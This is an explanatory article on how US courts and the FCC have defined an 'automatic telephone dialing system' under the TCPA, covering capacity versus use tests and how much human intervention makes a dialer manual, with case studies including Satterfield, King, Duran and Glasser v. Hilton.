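# How regulators draw the line between automated systems and human-operated tools

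## Why does it matter whether a system counts as automatic?

Many laws restrict an act only when a machine performs it. A company may need a person's permission before software dials their phone, but not before an employee dials it by hand. Data protection law and the rules on hiring, trading and driving draw similar distinctions. Legislators now have to do the same for AI agents, which plan and take a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step. In all these fields, someone has to decide how much a machine must do, and how little a person must do, before an act counts as automatic.

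The longest dispute of this kind was over what counts as an "autodialer", or "automatic telephone dialing system". Using one triggers some of the limits in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the United States law that restricts automated calls and texts, for which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules. Companies, consumers, regulators and judges argued over the definition for three decades, largely because it could decide whether a company owed nothing or millions of dollars.

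### Why legislators single out machines

Automation makes it cheap to place many calls. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, in its report *Telephone Advertising Consumer Rights Act* (1991), said that automatic dialing systems delivered a company's message without "the normal cost of human intervention". The committee put the average telephone solicitor at 60 calls a day and a dialing machine at up to 1,000. A business that pays wages for every call has some reason to choose its numbers carefully, but less reason as the cost of a call falls. Cheap calls can also be useful. The Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises Congress, described automated political calls as an inexpensive way to reach hundreds or thousands of voters quickly.

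The figure of 1,000 calls was the machines' capacity, and their owners may have used them far less. The Senate Commerce Committee's report *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991) cited data that more than 180,000 solicitors used such machines to call more than 7 million Americans a day, or about 39 people per solicitor. These numbers are rough, and the two committees may not have counted the same things. Still, lawmakers seem to have been reacting to what the machines could do as well as to the calls already arriving, and the difference between capability and actual use later divided the FCC and the courts.

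Automation also removes the human caller, who might hesitate. The Senate committee wrote that automated calls "do not allow the caller to feel the frustration of the called party". Steve Hamm, who headed South Carolina's consumer affairs department, testified that people wished they could slam the phone down on a live human being so that the organization calling them would understand how angry they were. A Manhattan resident told The Christian Science Monitor, for its report *Congress Caps Faxes, Phone-Sales*, about hanging up on robots immediately but sometimes giving human callers a sassy reply.

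Automated calls in 1991 could tie up a person's answering machine and phone line for longer than live calls did. According to the Senate committee, live callers usually hung up soon after reaching an answering machine, while a recorded message could fill the whole tape. Live callers could also hear the other person hang up and free the line at once. A dialing machine had to wait for a signal from the telephone network, which could take up to 32 seconds, and until then the person called could not phone for an ambulance.

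Some of the harm arose only when systems dialed many numbers. The House committee found that telemarketers often programmed their systems to dial sequential blocks of numbers, which included unlisted numbers and the lines of emergency services. A single sales call to a hospital is a nuisance, but a machine dialing consecutive numbers could occupy every line of a business and stop anyone there from calling out.

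Opinion surveys gave weaker support for treating machines differently. The House committee cited a 1990 Roper Organization poll of 2,000 adults, in which 70 percent found sales calls from a computer "very annoying" and 67 percent said the same of sales calls from people. That three-point gap is little evidence that a recorded pitch feels much worse than a human one. The case for singling out machines rests more on how many calls they make and on the absence of anyone able to stop or adjust a call.

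### What the TCPA requires

Congress declared in the TCPA that residential customers considered automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, regardless of their content or who placed them. More than half the states already had telemarketing laws, but callers could avoid them by operating from another state. President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on December 20, 1991, although his administration had opposed it. In his *Statement on Signing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991), Bush praised the Act's aim but warned that it could curtail legitimate business. He said he signed it because the FCC would have ample authority to protect legitimate practices.

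Under 47 U.S.C. § 227(a)(1), equipment is an autodialer if it has the capacity to do two things: "store or produce" telephone numbers for calling, "using a random or sequential number generator", and dial those numbers. This wording was still in the U.S. Code, under *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, in May 2026.

That definition doesn't mention a person. The House committee's draft had a third part, which required the equipment to be able to deliver a recorded message "without initial live operator assistance", but Congress enacted the Senate's version, which had only the other two parts. Much of the later trouble arises because the complaints that produced the law were about cheap mass calling, missing human judgment and blocked lines, while the definition describes how a machine gets its numbers.

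The main restriction is that, outside emergencies, nobody may use an autodialer to call a mobile phone without the "prior express consent" of the person called. The Senate committee noted that mobile customers then paid for each incoming call. The rule also protects pagers, emergency lines and the rooms of hospital patients. Scott, Conley and Apacible-Bernardo explain in *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls* that telemarketing requires written consent, while informational calls generally need only ordinary consent. People can also withdraw consent. FCC rules effective November 25, 2026 allow callers to choose a single channel for withdrawals if they disclose it clearly, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026).

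Two other parts of the TCPA do not depend on the autodialer definition. The Act separately bans the use of "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones and homes without consent, whatever equipment places the calls. And the do-not-call rules, as Scott and colleagues point out, apply to sales calls that a person dials by hand. A company that keeps its equipment outside the definition therefore avoids the autodialer limits but must still follow these rules.

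### What 10,000 texts can cost

A person who receives an unlawful autodialed call can sue for actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. If the caller broke the law "willfully or knowingly", the judge may award up to three times that amount, so $500 can become $1,500.

If a furniture chain uses an autodialer to send one advertising text to each of 10,000 mobile phones without consent, it owes $500 per text, or $5 million, and a judge who finds the violation willful can raise that to $15 million. If it sends the same texts with other equipment, it owes nothing under the autodialer provision. In *Duran v. La Boom Disco*, the sender admitted sending the marketing texts at issue. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the sender was liable if its texting platforms were autodialers, and that otherwise the plaintiff "has no case".

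The example assumes that a text is a "call". In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a text is a call under § 227(b), the subsection that contains the autodialer limit. A few months later, the Seventh Circuit held that texts are not "telephone calls" under § 227(c)(5), which lets people sue over do-not-call violations. The two rulings concern different subsections, but a commentary in the National Law Review predicts that defendants will use the Seventh Circuit's reasoning to challenge the broader idea that a call includes a text. Judges have more room to disagree than they once did because, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) notes, the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that lower courts need not follow the FCC's readings of the TCPA.

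Few people would hire a lawyer over $500, but in a class action one plaintiff sues on behalf of everybody who received the same message, so small claims add up to large sums. According to the National Law Review's *MIDYEAR LITIGATION REPORT* (2025), which presents the defendants' view, a class action commonly exposes a business to billions of dollars in potential liability, because plaintiffs can seek up to $1,500 per violation and have four years to sue. That figure is an upper limit and doesn't show what companies actually pay.

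The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, in *What Is an "Automatic Telephone Dialing System" Under the TCPA*, once estimated that many, if not most, TCPA cases depended on whether the equipment was an autodialer. The Supreme Court narrowed the definition in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), but TCPA litigation overall continued. TCPAWorld, in *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026), counted 1,250 class actions in the first seven months of 2025 and more in the same months of 2026, despite a drop in July from 198 to 108. Those totals include voice and do-not-call claims, so they do not show how many cases still depend on the equipment.

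### Four ways to reach a list of phones

A number generator makes up telephone numbers at random or in sequence, so the caller needs no list. A predictive dialer calls the next numbers on a stored list while salespeople are still talking, timing the calls so that a salesperson is free when someone answers. In batch sending, a person loads a list, writes a message and gives one command, and software then sends the message to every number. A click-to-send platform prepares each call or message but places or sends it only when a person clicks.

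The furniture chain could send its 10,000 texts by batch or by click-to-send, and the recipients could not tell which it had used. Click-to-send takes far more work than a single batch command, but a worker who clicks once a second can still send all 10,000 texts in under three hours. That is far more than the 60 calls a day that the average solicitor made in 1991. Requiring a click per message therefore preserves most of the high volume at low cost that worried Congress. Whether it also preserves any human judgment depends on what the worker sees and is free to do in the second before each click.

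### Threshold definitions and how they fail

The autodialer definition determines whether a law applies at all. The do-not-call rules also cover only certain calls, such as sales calls, but they don't depend on how a call is dialed. Under the autodialer definition, a small difference in equipment can determine whether a business faces the full consent rule and full damages, or neither. Businesses therefore have a strong reason to redesign their systems around the wording, perhaps by removing a feature or adding a click, even if the change makes no difference to the people they contact.

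A legal definition of an automatic system can cover too much. In 2015 the FCC read the word "capacity" in the definition of an autodialer to include abilities that equipment would gain from added software. Since an app can make almost any phone store and dial random numbers, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. concluded that this reading would turn every smartphone into an autodialer, and set the reading aside. Under the FCC's reading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is An Autodialer?* (2020), an ordinary person could have faced liability for any uninvited call from a smartphone to another mobile phone.

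A legal definition of "automatic" can also cover too little. Yahoo ran a system that automatically sent text messages to stored mobile numbers. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney report that a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the system was not an autodialer because it could not use a random or sequential number generator. The law's consent rule for autodialers therefore did not apply to it, even though most people would call a system that sends texts by itself automatic.

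Both problems grow as technology changes. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how smartphones and cloud-based communication apps upset earlier assumptions about what an autodialer is. Congress had defined autodialers by a technical feature common in the machines of 1991. Companies later reached the same call volume by using stored lists, and phones that nobody used for mass calling became capable of running the old feature. A broader reading of the definition covers the list-based systems but also sweeps in more ordinary phones, so neither side in the litigation could settle the matter simply by asking for a broader or narrower one.

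The same three questions keep coming up in these disputes and in the other fields where the law separates automatic systems from human-operated tools: what the machine can do, what the person did, and which act the law is judging.

If the furniture chain's software could generate random numbers but the chain only ever used a customer list, a test of capacity and a test of actual use would give opposite results. From 2003 onward, the FCC treated the ability to dial "without human intervention" as the main characteristic of an autodialer. The chain's employee might have chosen every recipient and then pressed one button, or chosen none of them and pressed a button 10,000 times, and that phrase alone does not settle which of these counts as intervention.

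The answer depends largely on which act one examines. If the act is launching the campaign, a person did it in both versions. If it is sending each text, only the employee who clicked 10,000 times took part. If it is deciding who should receive one, only the employee who picked the recipients did. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar choice in *Howard*, under the separate voice ban. The political text in that case included a video with a recorded voice, which played only if the recipient tapped it. The judges looked at how the call began and ruled for the sender because it began without a voice.

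## Should a rule cover what equipment can do or what it was used to do?

Congress defined an autodialer by what equipment "has the capacity" to do. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether equipment used to send a text message could meet that definition even if the sender had worked from a list and never generated a number.

The publisher Simon & Schuster hired a marketing firm, ipsh!, to advertise the Stephen King novel *Cell* by text. ipsh! obtained a list of 100,000 mobile numbers of people registered with a ringtone website, and another company, mBlox, sent the messages. Laci Satterfield, who had signed up with the website, received one of the texts and sued. The trial judge ruled for the publisher, partly because its equipment did not store, produce or call randomly or sequentially generated numbers. In *Satterfield v. Simon & Schuster, Inc.*, Smith (2009), writing for the Ninth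 Circuit, held that the trial judge had asked the wrong question, because a system need not actually generate such numbers and "need only have the capacity to do it".

Satterfield still had to prove that capacity. Her expert testified that the system automatically sent texts to stored numbers, and that the difference between stored and random numbers was merely technical, but did not say that the equipment could generate numbers. The president of mBlox testified that it could not. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to resolve the question. At $500 a text, a campaign that reached the whole list would have cost $50 million in damages, and the outcome might have depended on a feature that nobody said the company had used.

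The ruling also did not address equipment that had no number generator but to which a programmer could have added one in an afternoon.

### The FCC counts what software could add

The messaging app makers Glide and TextMe and a trade group, the Professional Association for Customer Engagement (PACE), later asked the FCC to limit "capacity" to what equipment can do at the time of the call. The FCC refused in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015), writing that the capacity of equipment "is not limited to its current configuration but also includes its potential functionalities".

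The FCC argued partly from precedent. In 2003 it had classed predictive dialers as autodialers because the hardware, "when paired with certain software", could store or produce numbers and dial them. The agency now reasoned that if the hardware had the capacity before anyone attached the software, capacity must include abilities that software can add. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai*, Pai argued that the equipment in the earlier decisions could already dial random or sequential numbers when the calls were made, and that the FCC had merely said it made no difference if the caller used a list instead. Potential capacity also would not have covered every machine the FCC wanted to regulate, because, according to *Unplanned Obsolescence*, some predictive dialers could not generate random numbers even after modification.

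The FCC's practical arguments were better. It warned that a present-ability test could leave little or no modern dialing equipment inside the definition. The test could also make violations hard to prove, because a system may have several functions and someone would have to establish which of them placed each call. The person who answers the phone cannot tell, and the caller usually has the records.

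The same order also addressed whether companies could avoid the law by dividing the equipment between them. A beauty salon had advertised by text through two companies. Textmunications stored the customers' numbers, and Air2Web transmitted the messages. Both argued that they had no autodialer, because neither company's equipment could do both jobs. The FCC answered that the Act regulates a dialing "system", and that separately owned pieces can form one if together they have the required capacity.

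The FCC did require "more than a theoretical potential" for equipment to be modified into an autodialer, and it excluded rotary-dial phones because the changes needed would be so extreme. But most disputes concern equipment between a rotary phone and a commercial dialer that lacks one piece of software, and *Unplanned Obsolescence* faults the FCC for never specifying how much modification was too much. *Oral Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* compares the approach to aviation officials regulating cars because cars could fly with enough modifications, then offering a skateboard as an example of a vehicle their rules don't cover.

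Pai objected that the FCC had abandoned the ordinary meaning of "capacity". He argued that Green Bay's football stadium, which has 80,000 seats, does not have the capacity to seat all 104,000 of the city's residents just because a builder could enlarge it. The FCC replied that modern dialing equipment, unlike a stadium, can often be changed remotely and with little effort. That distinction is fair, but it helps the FCC less than it seems to, because smartphones are among the easiest devices to change and the same reasoning could cover them.

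Pai gave the example of Jim, who meets Jane at a party, gets her number from a mutual friend and texts her the next day to suggest lunch. If Jim's smartphone counts as an autodialer, Jane can sue him for $500. The FCC answered that it had no evidence of anyone suing a friend or relative over normal smartphone use, and that it would keep watching complaints and lawsuits. Pai found little comfort in this, because until then nobody had thought that the TCPA prohibited such texts.

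Pai also answered the warning that no modern equipment would qualify by arguing that the law had done what Congress wanted if telemarketers had given up random and sequential dialing. His argument is convincing if Congress wanted to stop machines from dialing hospitals and unlisted numbers by chance, but less so if it wanted to limit cheap mass calling, which had continued with stored lists.

### From one app to every smartphone

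The FCC's *Notice of Multicircuit Petitions for Review* (2015) lists three petitions filed against the order on July 14, four days after its release. They came from PACE, Sirius XM (a radio company) and ACA International (a trade association of debt collectors). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the combined challenges. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), it upheld the FCC's rules on withdrawing consent but set aside the agency's account of which equipment counts as an autodialer.

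The judges started from the FCC's premise that a device's capacity includes features that software can add. On that premise, every smartphone has the capacity to autodial from the day its owner buys it, even if the owner never downloads a dialing app. The FCC also required consent for all calls from such a device, including those that did not use its autodialing features. It followed that anyone who used a smartphone to call or text an acquaintance's mobile phone without prior consent broke federal law and owed at least $500.

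Congress wrote the law to address hundreds of thousands of telemarketers, but under this reading it would constrain "hundreds of millions of everyday callers". The judges in *ACA International* called this "an unreasonably expansive interpretation of the statute". The FCC's assurance about friends and relatives did not justify it, because the assurance concerned who was likely to sue, not whether Jim's text was lawful.

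The challengers wanted the D.C. Circuit to say that capacity means "present ability", and the court did not quite do so. The judges observed that almost any idea of capacity "contemplates some future functioning state" and some act that brings it about. A commercial dialer that is switched off for the night cannot dial anyone until someone turns it on, opens a program or chooses a setting, yet few people would say that it has lost its capacity to dial. The judges therefore thought that the labels "present" and "potential" mattered less than how much it takes to make the equipment work as an autodialer, which can range from "the simple flipping of a switch" to "a top-to-bottom reconstruction of the equipment".

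Effort alone does not solve the smartphone problem, though it is a sensible way to think about a machine. Installing an app takes about as long as finding a setting in a menu, so if effort were the only test, a phone without the app would be much closer to the switch than to the reconstruction. Pai had also argued, in attacking the FCC, that downloading an app is trivial.

The Act forbids making certain calls "using" an autodialer, which O'Rielly had taken to mean that a caller must actually use its autodialing function. The D.C. Circuit noted that under this reading, a broad definition of an autodialer would matter much less. A phone that could become an autodialer would create no liability unless its owner installed the software and used it for the call in question. But the challengers had not disputed the FCC's view that any call from a capable device counts, so the judges left the question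 undecided and said the agency could revisit it.

### What the equipment can do now

The Second Circuit had put Araceli King's case against Time Warner Cable on hold until that decision. The company used a system that checked its billing records, found customers more than 30 days late and dialed them automatically. It had attached King's number to another customer's account by mistake and called her 163 times in about a year. After the tenth call, King asked the company to stop. The trial judge, who relied on a press release because the FCC had not yet issued its 2015 order, found the system to be an autodialer and awarded triple damages of $229,500 for the remaining 153 calls.

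Lynch (2018), writing for the Second Circuit in *King v. Time Warner Cable Inc.*, rejected the FCC's broad reading of "capacity." The opinion held that the word refers to the functions a device can currently perform without changes to its hardware or software, whether or not those functions were used during the call. Lynch compared this to hiring, where an employer who wants someone with the capacity to do engineering work will consider a qualified engineer who needs some instruction, but presumably not a person who might get an engineering degree one day. Lynch added that the law did not need to cover devices with only theoretical potential, because they cannot cause the harm that worried Congress until they gain the real ability.

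That last argument is strong when the ability is easy to detect once gained. But software can lose a feature as quickly as it gained one, and a plaintiff may not get to examine the software until long after the calls.

Lynch adopted the D.C. Circuit's switch test for features that are already present but inactive. Under this test, a device is an autodialer if it contains the necessary features, even if someone still has to activate them, but not if someone would have to add them. This draws a firmer line than a test based on effort. A smartphone without a suitable app is outside the definition, however easy the app is to download.

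The line can still treat nearly identical products differently. Suppose one company sells dialing software with a number generator that stays locked until the customer pays for a key, and a competitor sends the same generator as a download after payment. Customers of either company could start using the generator within a minute, but under *King* the locked one probably counts as part of what the software can do, and the one not yet downloaded probably does not. Lynch accepted that courts might have to investigate case by case how much it takes to activate a device's autodialing features. The Second Circuit sent the case back because the evidence did not show what Time Warner's system could do or what changes it would have needed.

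The Third Circuit had reached essentially the same conclusion three days earlier in *Dominguez v. Yahoo*, which concerned the automatic text service that the Pennsylvania judge had ruled was not an autodialer. Lynch reported that the plaintiff had to show that Yahoo's equipment "had the present capacity to function as an autodialer".

Both courts rejected potential capacity as the test, but neither adopted actual use instead. *King* expressly ruled out a test of actual use, and the legislative history partly supports this. Trade groups for retailers and direct marketers had asked Congress to define autodialers by their actual use, and in 1990 the House committee declined. Critics had warned that the definition might cover office computers. The committee replied that the bill restricted only the "active 'use'" of such equipment to deliver recorded sales messages without a live operator. As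 Lynch pointed out, this answer was incomplete even then, because another part of the bill restricted autodialed calls to mobile phones, apparently with or without a recording. The final Act kept that restriction, so the limit the committee had relied on did not protect people who called mobile phones.

This history shows that Congress did not want "use" in the definition. It is weaker evidence against O'Rielly's argument, which rests on the word "using" in the prohibition. A legislature could sensibly define a class of machines by what they can do and then forbid only certain uses of them.

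### One phone under three tests

Three versions of an example show how the tests differ. Suppose Jim texts Jane without her consent, and a mass-texting app can generate random phone numbers and text them, which gives a phone everything the definition requires. In the first version, Jim has never installed the app. In the second, he has installed it but types the message to Jane in the ordinary way. In the third, the app sends the message.

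| State of Jim's phone | Potential capacity | Present capacity | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| App installed but unused | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| App sends the text | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The potential-capacity column shows the FCC's 2015 position. That test covers every phone in every condition, so it doesn't distinguish automatic equipment from anything else.

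The present-capacity rule in *King* and *Dominguez* protects people who never install an autodialing app. For those who do, the smartphone problem remains on a smaller scale. If Jim installed the app to organize a charity event and forgot about it, the lunch invitation he typed by hand is an autodialed text. The same invitation would have been lawful if he had deleted the app that morning, although Jane would have noticed no difference.

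A rule based on actual use gives the answers most people would probably expect for Jim. It works less well for a business such as the furniture chain, because someone has to check the chain's claim that it used only its customer list.

### For and against capacity rules

The main argument for judging equipment by its capacity is that such rules are harder to evade. Under an actual-use test, a company can retain a prohibited function, use it when convenient and keep poor records. A present-capacity test requires the company to remove the function, and under a potential-capacity test even removal may not help, because the company could restore it. In its earlier rulings, the FCC described the capacity requirement as a guard against circumvention.

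People can also check capacity before any harm occurs. A buyer can ask what a system does, and an inspector can test it without waiting for a complaint, which is one reason some rules for automated vehicles depend on what a vehicle can do. The TCPA makes little use of this advantage, because it does not require dialing equipment to be approved before use, and a private claim arises only after a call. By then, capacity is a question for expert witnesses. In both *Satterfield* and *King*, appeals courts sent the case back because the evidence did not settle what the equipment could do. A capacity rule spares the parties from reconstructing each call, but they still have to establish how the software worked at the time.

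The strongest objection to capacity rules is that they impose liability for a feature that may have affected nobody. Jim's unused app did not make the text to Jane cheaper to send or harder to refuse. A business can face a $500 claim over an ordinary message because of a feature that came with its software. Some businesses will remove a dangerous feature, which is the purpose of the law. Others may give up equipment that has lawful uses, or stop sending messages that customers like, such as the school alerts and notices of power cuts and flight delays that O'Rielly mentioned.

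The objection has grown stronger as dialing has moved from special machines to general-purpose computers. In 1991, a machine that could dial numbers in sequence was probably meant for that, so its capacity was decent evidence of its use. Capacity is much weaker evidence for a phone or an office computer, which can do thousands of things its owner will never use it for.

A legislature could keep some of the benefits of both approaches by treating capacity as evidence of use. If equipment had the prohibited function when it placed a call, the law could presume that the caller used it unless the caller proved otherwise. This would meet the FCC's concern about proof, because the party with the records would have to produce them. Jim could show the message in his phone's ordinary texting history. A company without reliable logs would lose because it could not rebut the presumption.

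But choosing between capacity and use can't fix a definition that names the wrong function. ipsh! could text 100,000 people from a list whether or not its equipment could generate phone numbers. The FCC's other test, whether equipment can dial "without human intervention", shifts attention from the machine to its operator.

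## How much must a person do before a dialer stops being automatic?

The FCC introduced the phrase "human intervention" in 2003 to explain why it classed predictive dialers, which call people on a stored list, with machines that generate numbers to call. The phrase does not appear in the TCPA's definition of an autodialer. By then, many telemarketers had switched from random dialing to lists of likely customers, which worked better for them, but they were calling more than ever. *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (Sutton, 2020), an appeals court opinion about sales calls, repeats FCC estimates that telemarketers attempted 18 million calls a day in 1991 and 104 million in 2002.

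Older and newer dialers got their numbers in different ways, so the FCC looked at how they dialed them. It described the "basic function" of both as "to dial numbers without human intervention", and it repeated this in 2008. The FCC's 2015 order only restated the phrase, though some law-firm posts date it to that order. The test has some basis in the statute, because the defined term is "automatic telephone dialing system" and the D.C. Circuit thought "automatic" seemed to mean non-manual dialing.

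The FCC had used the phrase to bring more equipment under the law, but companies could also use it to argue that some equipment was not covered. If an autodialer dials without a person, then equipment that needs a person is not an autodialer. *Brief in Opposition* (Johnson and Dvoretzky, 2021), written for the timeshare company Hilton Grand Vacations, says that after 2003 a business could either keep its automated dialer and risk lawsuits or pay for less efficient equipment that required a person to act.

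In 2015 the FCC repeated that an autodialer's basic function was to dial without human intervention, but it refused to confirm that equipment without this ability fell outside the definition. That contradiction was one reason the D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's account of autodialers in 2018. Judges then had to decide for themselves how much a person had to do before a dialer stopped being automatic.

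### The steps of a campaign

Suppose the furniture chain wants to reach its 10,000 customers. A person or software has to compile the list, write the message, choose the time, start the run, select each number and dial it. Systems differ in which of these steps people do.

| Step | Predictive dialer | Batch sending | Click-to-send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the list | Person | Person | Person |
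| Write the message | Person | Person | Person |
| Choose the time | Software, for each call | Person, once | Person, for each message |
| Start the run | Person | Person | Person |
| Select each number | Software | Software | Usually software |
| Dial it | Software | Software | Software, after a click |

A workable test has to specify which steps count, because in every system compared here a person does something and software transmits the digits. If any human act were enough to make a system manual, none of these systems would be automatic. But tapping a friend's name on a phone would be automatic dialing if the only question were whether software transmits the digits.

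The table also combines two parts of dialing. Someone or something gives the command to contact a particular number, and equipment then transmits it. On an old telephone, a person did both by turning the dial. A click-to-send platform separates them, so courts could agree on how such a platform worked and still disagree about who had dialed.

### One command for hundreds of texts

In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* (2018), the gym operator Crunch argued that its texting system was not an autodialer unless it could run without any human intervention. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, writing that Congress had targeted equipment that could dial automatically, and that common sense suggests somebody must first turn it on or set it going. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Owens, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) quotes the passage in full. The decision established that starting a machine does not make it manual,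 but the court did not specify what would make it manual.

The courts faced a harder case in *Duran v. La Boom Disco, Inc*. In March 2016, Radames Duran saw a Facebook advertisement for La Boom Disco, a nightclub in Queens, New York, and texted a code to get free admission to a party. The club then texted him advertisements for more than a year and a half. Duran alleged at least 300 texts, while the club counted 121. Cabranes (2020), writing for the Second Circuit, explains that the club used two online programs, ExpressText and EZ Texting, that could text hundreds of numbers at once. People uploaded the list of numbers and the message, chose when to send it and started the sending.

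The trial judge ruled for the club in 2019 because the program's user chose the time. The FCC had written in 2003 that the main feature of predictive dialing software was its timing function. The judge reasoned that if automatic timing makes a predictive dialer automatic, a program whose user picks the time is not an autodialer. The National Law Review's *Using Prior FCC Rulings and Focusing on Human Intervention* presents the ruling as an example of a case decided on human involvement, separately from the dispute over number generators.

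This test has some merit, since a person who chooses the time can keep advertisements from arriving at 3 a.m. But the club's employee chose the time once for everyone on the list, so that choice would have made the system manual whether it sent ten texts or 10,000.

The Second Circuit rejected the timing test in April 2020. The law firm Severson & Werson reprints the passage, in which Cabranes pointed out that the club's programs were not predictive dialers, so they did not need to have a predictive dialer's main feature. The TCPA also predates the use of predictive dialers. Many early autodialers could not choose when to call, so the trial judge's test would have excluded them from a law that Congress wrote with such machines in mind.

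Cabranes looked instead at the word "dial" in the statute. To dial is to enter a number to reach another telephone, by turning a disc or pressing buttons. Someone who clicks "send" in a mass-texting program may be instructing the system to dial, but is "one step removed" from dialing. Cabranes added that if clicking "send" counted as dialing, it would be hard to imagine any automatic system, because somebody always has to press a button or flip a switch. That would defeat the purpose of a law aimed at equipment that can reach thousands of phones at once at little cost.

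Every machine needs a start button, so pressing one cannot be what makes a system manual. This argument is convincing when one click starts a whole campaign, but weaker when the system requires a click for each message. No autodialer needs 10,000 clicks to send 10,000 texts, so a court could treat those clicks as dialing, and the law would still cover systems that send a whole campaign after one click.

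If a click never counts as dialing, then tapping a name in a phone's contact list doesn't either, which revives the concern that every smartphone is an autodialer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Second Circuit avoided this problem in a footnote by calling the tap "a form of speed-dialing or constructive dialing", equivalent to entering the number. A person tapping a contact selects one number, whereas the nightclub's employee told a program to work through a separate list.

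The Seventh Circuit had taken a similar approach to a mass-texting system in *Blow v. Bijora* (2017). People wrote the messages, decided when to send them and pressed a button, but the judges found human involvement unnecessary "at the precise point of action barred by the TCPA", which they took to be sending the texts to hundreds or thousands of phones.

*Duran* is no longer binding precedent because the Supreme Court vacated it in 2021, as the Second Circuit notes in a later order in the same case, *Duran v. La Boom Disco, Inc* (2025). The original decision is still one of the fullest judicial discussions of how a person's click affects whether a dialer counts as automatic.

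### One click for each call

Hilton Grand Vacations used a system called Intelligent Mobile Connect to call Melanie Glasser, a member of Hilton's hotel loyalty program, 13 times about vacation offers. Each week a marketing team set criteria for the customers it wanted to reach. The system selected the matching records and displayed them to employees known in the litigation as clicker agents.

A clicker agent's screen showed a customer's name and number and a button labeled "Make Call". It also showed how many sales agents were free and how many customers were on hold. When the clicker pressed the button, the system sent the number to a server, which dialed it. If somebody answered, the system connected them to a sales agent. The clicker never spoke to anyone. Owens and colleagues, who wrote for three consumer groups supporting Glasser, say the clickers worked in Orlando, Florida, the server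 was in Florence, Kentucky, and the sales agents were in various places.

In *Glasser v. Hilton* (2018), the trial court in the Middle District of Florida ruled for Hilton. Hilton maintained that an employee's click initiated the call, while Glasser argued that the click only put a number in a queue for a computer to dial. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can order a call that a machine then carries out. According to a part of the ruling that Severson & Werson reproduces, Glasser's own expert conceded that the system would not have dialed the number without a click.

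The Eleventh Circuit affirmed in January 2020, mainly because Hilton's equipment did not use randomly or sequentially generated numbers. Sutton, who wrote the opinion, added that even if the law covered machines that dial from stored lists, Hilton's system was not automatic, because "[a]n employee's choice initiates every call". He accepted that turning on a machine would not be enough human involvement, but he thought Hilton's employees did far more than that and that the system required "meaningful human interaction".

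Sutton compared the click to telling a smartphone to call a stored contact, which nobody would call automatic dialing. The mechanics are similar, since in both cases a person gives a command and a device transmits the digits. The comparison is less persuasive about the "choice", because a person who taps a friend's name has decided whom to call, while Hilton's software had already chosen the customer and the clicker decided only whether and when to press the button.

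Martin, one of the three judges, dissented in part but agreed with the majority that there was "too much human intervention" in Hilton's system. All three judges therefore treated one click per call as enough to keep a system from being an autodialer, though they disagreed about the rest of the definition. The disagreement concerned another part of the case, in which a student loan servicer had called Tabitha Evans 35 times. Martin would have held that the servicer's equipment was an autodialer because it could store numbers and dial them automatically.

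Martin also used human intervention to answer one of the majority's worries. Sutton had warned that if the law covered stored lists, a call placed by voice command or an automatic "I'm driving" text could cost a phone's owner $500. Martin replied that a voice command almost certainly involves too much human intervention, and that neither example involves dialing several numbers at once. The second point is needed to exclude the driving message, because nobody does anything when the phone sends it, which makes this harmless reply more automatic, in the ordinary sense, than any of Hilton's sales calls.

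### What could the clickers decide?

Owens and colleagues accused Hilton of hiring people to "mindlessly click a button". They cited testimony from the equipment's maker that a clicker could not skip a number without stopping work entirely. They also argued that clickers could not decide when the server would dial, because the system would not place a call unless a sales agent was available. A software setting called the "governor" controlled how many calls the system could make per available agent.

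The trial judge read the evidence differently and found that the clickers controlled the pace of calling, based on what they saw on their screens. This is plausible too, since the screens showed how many sales agents were free and how many customers were waiting. The clickers probably had some influence over timing, within limits the software set, but none over whom to call. The consumer groups wanted a trial to establish how much discretion the clickers had. The appeals court saw no need for one, since nobody disputed that each call required a click.

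According to the brief, Hilton made 15.9 million calls in six months, which is roughly 87,000 a day, or about one a second. The brief also gives a rate of more than 2.6 calls a second, which does not match its total. At the rate of 60 calls a day that Congress heard about in 1991, Hilton would have needed about 1,450 solicitors working seven days a week. If the law had applied and none of the people called had consented, damages at $500 a call would have been nearly $8 billion.

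The clicks apparently made little difference to the people who answered. Owens and colleagues cite testimony that some of them had to wait for a sales agent, and argue that other calls connected with no agent on the line, as happens with ordinary autodialers. Hilton's lawyers said clickers could not place calls when no sales agent was free. But an agent who is free when the phone starts ringing may be busy by the time somebody answers, so this limit would not have prevented every delay.

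Hilton also ran a system that dialed automatically. One of its documents assigned that system to calls outside the TCPA's consent rule, such as calls to landlines, and the clicker system to calls the rule covered. The consumer groups said the two systems looked identical except for the clickers, and called this evidence of a deliberate plan to evade the law. Johnson and Dvoretzky described the same decision as an expensive effort to comply with the law.

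The two sides largely agreed about what Hilton did and why, but disagreed about what the law required. If Congress wanted companies to get consent before making cheap calls in large numbers, the clickers defeated that purpose. But if Congress objected only to machines that dial by themselves, Hilton gave up the forbidden method and paid people to replace it. The FCC's phrase does not settle which Congress meant, because it describes how a machine works and not what is wrong with using it.

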